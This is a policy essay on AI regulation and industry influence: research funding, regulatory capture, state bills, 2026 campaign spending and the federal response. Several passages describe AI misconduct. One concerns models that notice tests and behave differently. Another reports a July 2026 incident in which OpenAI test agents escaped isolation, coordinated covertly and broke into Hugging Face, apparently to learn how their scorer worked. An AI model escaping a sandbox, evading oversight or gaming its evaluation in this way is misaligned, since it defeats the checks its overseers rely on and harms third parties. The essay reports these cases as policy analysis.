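More money from companies could make the evidence worse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in distorting research about itself. They write that companies used doubts about the science to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and that AI companies often both pay for the research and carry it out. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that most computer science academics in its sample had at some time taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

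Some of the distortion comes from undisclosed information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report from which other researchers could have learned what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen academics who called for "evidence-based" AI policy in a 2024 article had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president of Meta. A later note on the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

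An undisclosed affiliation doesn't make an argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues do not measure how much company money has changed the findings of AI research. Studies in other fields suggest how widely the effect of industry ties can vary. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). The effect is much smaller in research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that company-funded studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions.

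The rules governing the research may partly explain the difference. Regulators require drug companies to run recognised kinds of trials, whereas a tobacco company could commission a review from anyone it chose. AI safety research is still closer to the tobacco case. A company can decide which of its models outsiders may study, which questions to fund, and whether to publish. It may readily fund work on making its own models obedient but be less interested in tools that would help a government slow down the whole industry.

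Arm's-length funding removes some of these choices. Air pollution research offers a precedent. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines have jointly paid for the Health Effects Institute, whose own scientific committees choose and review the projects. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of a study that linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups had attacked the study, but the reanalysis, which they had partly funded, confirmed its main results.

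The Alignment Project has some of the same features. A government institute runs the selection, no single company supplies most of the money, and OpenAI said that its grant would not influence the choice of projects. Using only public money would further reduce the risk of company influence, but a university team with a government grant would still need a company's permission to study an unreleased model. That is why Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require on-site access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Casper and colleagues argue that if evidence is scarce because companies hold it, governments should first pass laws that make it available, rather than wait for better evidence before passing them.

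### Research that takes the place of a rule

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to influence the law, however well that technology works. When a company publishes its own safety evaluations and alignment methods, it encourages regulators to treat them as the standard. The company then controls both the technique and the definition of success, and a government may conclude that voluntary measures are enough. Even accurate research can therefore help a company avoid a binding rule.

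Kill-switch legislation is vulnerable to this. If Lieu's bill became law, Homeland Security would have three months to write a technical rule on a subject that AI companies understand much better than it does. The easiest course would be to copy what the largest companies already do, which would cost them almost nothing and leave their practices unchanged. The European code carries a similar risk, because each company decides how much danger is acceptable and justifies its own decision.

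But a voluntary method can also become the minimum requirement in a binding rule. DuPont's early research on substitutes let it argue for years that it was handling the problem responsibly, but because of the same research it could not later argue that a ban was impossible. Once a company has announced that it can stop every copy of a model it runs within ten minutes, it will struggle to tell a committee that a ten-minute rule is unworkable. Its rivals can still say so, but a legislator could ask them for the same demonstration. The outcome depends on who writes the final standard. Yew and Judge's objection is much weaker if an agency has its own engineers to decide whether ten minutes is fast enough.

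### If full control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the whole project will fail. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes four kinds of control through the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would do him good. As the car gets better at serving the passenger's interests, he has less say over where it goes.

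Yampolskiy argues that no form of control gives people both full control and full safety. He says explicit control is dangerous because people give bad orders, and can't be complete because a machine ordered to disobey fails to follow the order whatever it does. He also argues that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify the behaviour of a system more intelligent than they are, and that those who claim such a system can be controlled should have to prove it.

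The paradox that a machine can't obey an order to disobey is a weak basis for policy. Soldiers can't obey that order either, and armies still function. A legislator needs a machine that stops when an authorised person tells it to, which is a much smaller demand than satisfying every conceivable command. The argument about prediction is more serious. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. But an inspector doesn't have to assess every possible program, and can refuse to approve any system that its developer can't show to be safe.

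Limiting what a system is allowed to do may also be easier than predicting what it will think. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tested this by simulating agents that made discoveries by trial and error. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required a slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. Luuk's agents had no way to avoid the authorisation, but Yampolskiy worries that a superintelligent system would find one. The simulation supports permission requirements for agents that respect them, which may include most of the agents that companies sell today.

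If Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence, controllability research could still influence policy, because repeated failure would be evidence for a ban. Lieu seems to agree. He told CNN that if companies say they can't turn off rogue systems, "we might as well just pack up our bags", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. But researchers would have to publish their failures, and a company that pays for research into controlling its next product has an obvious reason not to want them published.

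### False assurance

Passing a test can make people less careful. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the shutdown bill might create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. He uses this as an argument against the bill, but it would apply to almost any safety standard, including those for cars and aircraft. Without a standard, companies may do less than the minimum.

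The statistical version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If an inspector tries to stop a model *n* times and succeeds every time, the true failure rate could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as about

3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, she can rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 per cent. If a company runs a million agents, up to about 10,000 of them could still fail to stop. To rule out a rate above one in a million, she would need about three million clean tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions and broke apart on its tenth. Even if one flight in four ended in disaster, the first nine would all be clean about 8 per cent of the time.

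The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that advanced models might behave differently under evaluation, and Anthropic has since told its investors that models may notice when they are being tested. If a model notices tests and behaves differently in them, three million clean tests might show only that it can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues concluded that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out.

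They proposed putting the burden of proof on the developer. Before going ahead, a company would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are within limits set by the government. Its claims would have to be ones that evidence could refute. Aviation and medical device companies already do this. The inspector would look for holes in the argument as well as run tests, and would leave a large margin for what the tests had missed. For a shutdown rule, she might ask what happens if the staff who operate the switch are misinformed, or if a hospital depends on the model when it has to be shut off. Lieu's bill touches on the hospital problem by requiring Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not require a company to submit a safety case before an emergency. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure,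 according to Broadband Breakfast, and that bill could add the requirement.

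## What AI companies lobby for

Lawmakers who write a testing bill like the one Lieu is drafting will need advice from AI companies, because few people outside them know which tests are practical. The companies will also have to pay for the tests the law requires. They may advise honestly or use their expertise to weaken the rules, and the argument's fifth premise, that company interests permit better policy, depends on which they do. The best evidence is what companies have asked for in state bills and how they and their executives have spent money on elections.

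### What counts as regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In Stigler's model, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep out new competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic of supporting regulation for this reason.

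Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a broader definition of capture, in which a policy must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that no company asked for and good laws that companies helped to write. It includes cases where companies obtain weak rules, or none.

Suppose Homeland Security is deciding how quickly a company must be able to shut down a model. If the company says it needs ten minutes to avoid destroying customers' data, and its engineers can prove it, the company is providing legitimate expertise, even though it benefits from being believed. If it asks for an hour to save money and officials refuse, its ordinary lobbying has failed. If officials grant the hour because hospitals need time to switch to another system, the company and the public want the same thing.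 Officials have been captured if they grant the hour because of the company's influence when ten minutes would be safe and practical.

Capture is therefore hard to prove from the text of a rule. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. People also disagree about what is in the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 goals. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing harm could disagree about whether the same weak law was a result of capture.

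### Would the company accept the larger burden?

A policymaker can ask whether a company would still back a rule that bound it more than its rivals. If the company cares only about profit, its gain from a rule is roughly

*s* × *R* − *C*,

where *C* is what the rule costs the company, *R* is what it costs rivals, and *s* is the share of the rivals' loss that comes to the company as new business. Suppose a rule costs the company $10 million and its rivals $40 million, and *s* is a half. The company gains $10 million, so it would back the rule even if it did nothing for safety. Swap the two costs and the company loses $35 million. If it still backs the rule, it must want something else that the rule provides, such as safety or a better reputation.

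Accepting the larger burden is good evidence that a company is sincere, but refusing it is poor evidence of greed, because the company may honestly fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. The test also measures only the company's motive, which can be selfish even when the law is good, or sincere when the law is bad.

In November 2026, Anthropic proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The proposal seems fairly unselfish, because Anthropic already uses unreleased models to speed up its research and would probably be among the first to wait. But a leading company might also like a rule that later delays everyone trying to catch up with it.

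### How companies gain influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American, three were from EU organisations and one was from a British organisation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways that industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

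| Channel | What it means | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who in turn influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
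| Media capture | Influencing press coverage that policymakers read | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the hardest to separate from honest education. One interviewee complained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Others worried that a company's voluntary safety policy becomes the starting point for the law. A company's briefing on how to test a model for loss of control could shift the debate to technical details and make the company's own policy the starting point for the law, while still being accurate and useful.

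The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hurt competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made enough commercial progress to want barriers against rivals. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This still makes sense for the largest developers, since a compliance bill of $10 million would add 1 per cent to the cost of such a training run.

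The interviews are also too old to show the current role of campaign money. In early 2024, four experts called donations and gifts an important channel of influence, but neither of the large AI election funds existed yet.

Some of the clearest examples of companies seeking weaker rules come from Europe. Wei and colleagues describe attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official previously known for criticising technology companies. He helped found the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. One interviewee said that 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

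*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identifies 249 instances of "capture mechanisms". The most common arguments for these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires speed. Under the two-part definition, however, proving capture also requires showing that the resulting policy was worse for the public.

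### What companies asked for in state bills

The first big test was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Developers could also have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Lieu's bill included a similar shutdown duty two years later.

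OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said that the bill would slow innovation and push companies out of California, and that Congress should regulate such risks. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Wiener made both changes in August and credited Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, and so did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Newsom vetoed it in September.

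The request, the change and the sponsor's explanation are all on record, so this is unusually good evidence of influence on particular clauses. It is much weaker evidence of regulatory capture. Anthropic argued that regulators did not yet know enough to prescribe precautions and that the threat of liability would make companies find good ones. A critic can reply that suing after a catastrophe is too late. Both positions are reasonable, and Anthropic's also reduced its own legal risk.

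Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown duty or its liability for catastrophes. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

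Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI sent the governor a letter asking him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The law has a narrower provision that lets a state agency accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's letter led to it. After the law passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction.

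Supporting SB 53 was a weak test of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company had published a safety framework since 2023 and the law required little beyond what it was already doing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. But OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks, so Anthropic gained little advantage over its main rivals, and it gave up the freedom to stop publishing its own framework.

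New York's RAISE Act changed more before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark complained that month that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, its sponsor in the lower house, answered that it covered only the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

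At its reported revenue rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A company could therefore decide that paying the fine was cheaper than complying, although the publicity would hurt it more than the fine.

Industry pressure is only one plausible reason for the weaker version. Hochul also wanted the two states' rules to match, which has advantages for officials as well as companies, and President Trump had just ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Amodei's claim that Anthropic helped pass Illinois's SB 315 is harder to assess than the record on SB 1047, because he does not identify a clause that Anthropic changed or a vote it won.

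Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with who checks AI companies. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct. A company would gain legal protection from SB 813's original design, so its support for the bill is weak evidence of its motives. Support for strict auditor independence rules would be stronger evidence, because those rules would limit a company's freedom to hire a business partner, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

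*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for private oversight partly because special interests could sway a central government regulator. It notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It gives more weight to the risk that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would press a regulator to protect them from AI. But if developers can choose among private certifiers, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one.

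### The money

Registered lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI spent about $260,000 lobbying the federal government in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to slightly more than $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, on issues including AI and child safety. The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite.

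Far more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", as WYSU (2026) reported.

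| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which puts AI super PACs' spending at only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker covers federal races, but the networks also spent on state ones. It may also omit money that passed through nonprofits.

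Leading the Future's early announcements overstated what it would spend. By April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It finished the election with just over $20 million left, which added to the $54 million makes about $74 million. That is close to the $75.1 million that White's project, Citation Needed, lists as raised by Leading the Future's committees. The rest of the $140 million may have been pledges, or gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

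Executives' donations do not always reflect company policy. The Brockmans gave their own money, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. A legislator may still find it hard to separate OpenAI's stated support for regulation from its president's support for a group that attacks regulators. Meta spends directly through committees it set up for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to put $65 million into them.

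### What the money changed

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the difference does not show that it spent its money better. To estimate the effect of the money, one would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

Direct donations show the same problem on a smaller scale. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received money from AI companies and executives but had no AI super PAC in their race. Thirteen reached a general election in which the Cook Political Report, which rates races, named a favourite. All 11 favourites won and both underdogs lost. In North Carolina's Senate race, industry donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to the Republican, Michael Whatley. Different donors may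 have preferred different candidates, but giving to both sides is also a sensible way to get meetings with whoever wins.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores because of the RAISE Act, while Public First and two other AI groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Despite this support, Bores lost to Micah Lasher. If Leading the Future aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, it failed, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same agenda (Fortune, 2026).

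Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other legislators more than to influence that one race. A state senator in Ohio who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would record that decision. But the attack also made Bores famous. He told Pluribus News that the race had brought to the forefront an issue people viewed as minor, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Because of the attack, Leading the Future also lost Brockman's second donation and the support of Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder.

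In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe election night as a rejection of Silicon Valley's largest donors. But strong national support for Democrats is enough to explain many of the defeats, and it also hurt the Republicans Public First had backed.

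Public First's successes have the same limitation. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, will enter the House after receiving its help. They would bring experience of writing AI laws regardless of who paid for their advertisements. If they would have won anyway, Public First contributed little to their later votes. Its help might still have bought goodwill, which a company could use to seek better rules or rules that suit it.

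Winning candidates do not necessarily vote as their donors want. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Many of the advertisements were not about AI. One for the Texas Republican Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A candidate who wins with such an advertisement has no mandate from voters to weaken AI rules, although he may feel grateful to its funders.

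Supporters of campaign spending point to the cryptocurrency industry, whose fund, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024. In 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. But few voters had strong views on stablecoins, whereas two-thirds of voters in NBC's 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, said members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI money.

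### Whether the companies' power will grow

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to work against restraint as they become richer. By restraint he means a government's ability to stop further frontier development, for example by banning training runs above a certain amount of computing power. He argues that the people who run AI companies got there partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and stand to gain enormously if development continues. They may also use their own AI systems to persuade the public.

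Anthropic's support for stricter rules is some evidence against this forecast, but those rules stop short of a ban. The company wants testing, disclosure and a slower pace, and Amodei calls a halt undesirable. Barnett could be right that companies would fight a ban even if several of them supported every weaker restriction.

He considers company influence reversible, but thinks the spread of better training methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. This makes delaying a law more serious than it looks, because a company that blocked one for two years might lose its influence at the next election, but the models it trained in the meantime would still exist.

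Foreign policy experts share some of Barnett's worry. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70 per cent expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors. Three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. Regulatory capture was among the respondents' top concerns, along with labour market disruption and the erosion of democracy, but Brandt and Segal do not say how many named it. The survey did not test whether capture has happened.

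Dickinson thinks that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific law, because each company has much to gain from a favourable clause while each member of the public has little to lose. He would rely mostly on older general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, which no AI company helped to write. That would avoid creating an AI agency that companies could capture. But companies could also lobby for AI to be left to general law, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared too little regulation. Courts also usually award damages after someone has been harmed, which is a poor remedy for an irreversible loss of control.

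### What this means for the fifth premise

AI companies have accepted disclosure laws much more readily than outside enforcement. Anthropic backed SB 53 and funded candidates who want more regulation, and OpenAI and Meta accepted disclosure laws after they passed. But three of the largest companies opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic came to favor it only after Wiener had reduced the state's power to act before a disaster. The premise is therefore much better supported for a law that makes companies publish their shutdown tests than for one that lets an official stop a release when a model fails them.

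One willing company is also not enough. Suppose that a bill must get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president's office, and has a 70 per cent chance at each stage once it has passed the one before. Its overall chance is

0.7⁴ = 0.24.

A supporter who makes one stage certain raises this to 0.34. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage lowers it to 0.12, and can choose whichever stage is easiest. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Even if Anthropic means everything it says about regulation, a rival, an investor or a trade association could still block a bill it supports by persuading only 41 senators.

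Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers and greater access for civil society. Legislators could also ask every company that comments on a bill to publish the exact amendments it wants, which would be cheaper. For example, Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 lets anyone compare its public support for regulation with what it asked Wiener to remove. A company that lobbies through private meetings or a trade association leaves no such record, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

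## What the warnings of 2026 changed

In 2026 several AI companies publicly asked for stricter rules, while some of their models caused incidents of the kind they had warned about. This makes the year a rough test of whether company warnings change policy. By early December, governments had responded with a voluntary federal review of new models, a one-page accord between President Trump and six companies, talks between the United States and China, and two auditing laws in California. Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

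Company warnings may explain only some of this. Accidents, a researcher's resignation and public worry also pushed in the same direction, sometimes in the same week.

### Mythos and the federal review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and members of the House soon told AI executives how much it worried them. Trump responded formally in June by ordering his administration to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks.

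The review began in early August. The Straits Times reported that its parameters were unclear and that industry observers doubted its force. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that the White House had outlined the review to a handful of technology companies but had published no specifics. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the administration to release the specifics, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under freedom of information law.

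Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers tested for loss of control or only for hacking, or what would happen if a company ignored a bad result. The review may have changed how companies release models, but the public cannot check whether it did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code and AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the escape and break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it on 21 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the agents were supposed to look for security flaws, but only inside the test.

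METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The attack was much harder to dismiss as hype than a forecast would have been, because the victim, Hugging Face, was a separate company and reported it first. A senator who distrusted OpenAI could still be sure that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, although OpenAI itself connected the break-in to its agents.

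The attack clearly prompted some official action. Senator Hawley wrote to Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role. He called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Lieu and Moran had drafted their shutdown bill before the attack became public, so it was not a response to the attack, though it appeared to be.

### Five days in September

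On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The next day Chris Lehane of OpenAI published a plan to lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and to build global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". LaCasse reports that OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

On 10 September the news site Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. People who knew about the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, and they thought it was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections on 3 November. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week.

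Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators, which it could do alone. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay within hours, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

OpenAI and Anthropic held similar views on whether AI was dangerous, but they differed on the bill that senators were negotiating. OpenAI was its strongest backer, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who said that the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

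Congress also had little time. When members returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before they went home to campaign. Members of Congress disagreed within parties as well as between them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, which put her at odds with Speaker Mike Johnson. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, while some Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting of catastrophic risks.

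Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". On the morning of 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled.

### The case against acting

Trump's main argument is that the United States must not lose the AI contest with China. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson told CNN that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, without smothering innovation, and to meet with the companies' executives.

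Johnson's point about haste has some force. Amodei gave a similar reason for not seeking a detailed law in 2023 and 2024. The point about China depends on how much a rule would slow American companies, which varies greatly among the rules under discussion.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would give a new AI Safety Board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release. If a company would otherwise have released a model at once, this would delay it by 45 days. But the delays need not add up, because the company's engineers can start on the next model in the meantime, so even the tenth model could be only 45 days late.

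In November, Anthropic proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, which would slow development more than Warner's bill would. If companies need each model to build the next, a sequence of four models includes three waits, and the fourth could arrive 180 to 270 days late. The delay would grow with every later model, and China would gain time unless it agreed to something similar. Johnson's argument is therefore much stronger against the waiting period than against Warner's bill.

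The administration's own statements also suggest that the United States could tolerate a short delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in models, but an official who believes the United States is years ahead cannot easily argue that a 45-day delay would erase that lead.

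Cruz raised different objections when Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Cruz thought the bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His objection alone was enough to block the bill. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

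### The White House accord

That same day, Trump had lunch with AI executives and then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. "Super intelligence" is the term he now wants federal officials to use for AI in general. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but no one from Amazon signed.

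Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to slow development or to show that it can shut a model down. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said of the companies, "they're going to be policing each other." When a reporter asked why the public should trust them to do it, he replied, "Because they're outstanding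 people."

Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, did not think it was enough for the companies to have good people. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise their share value instead.

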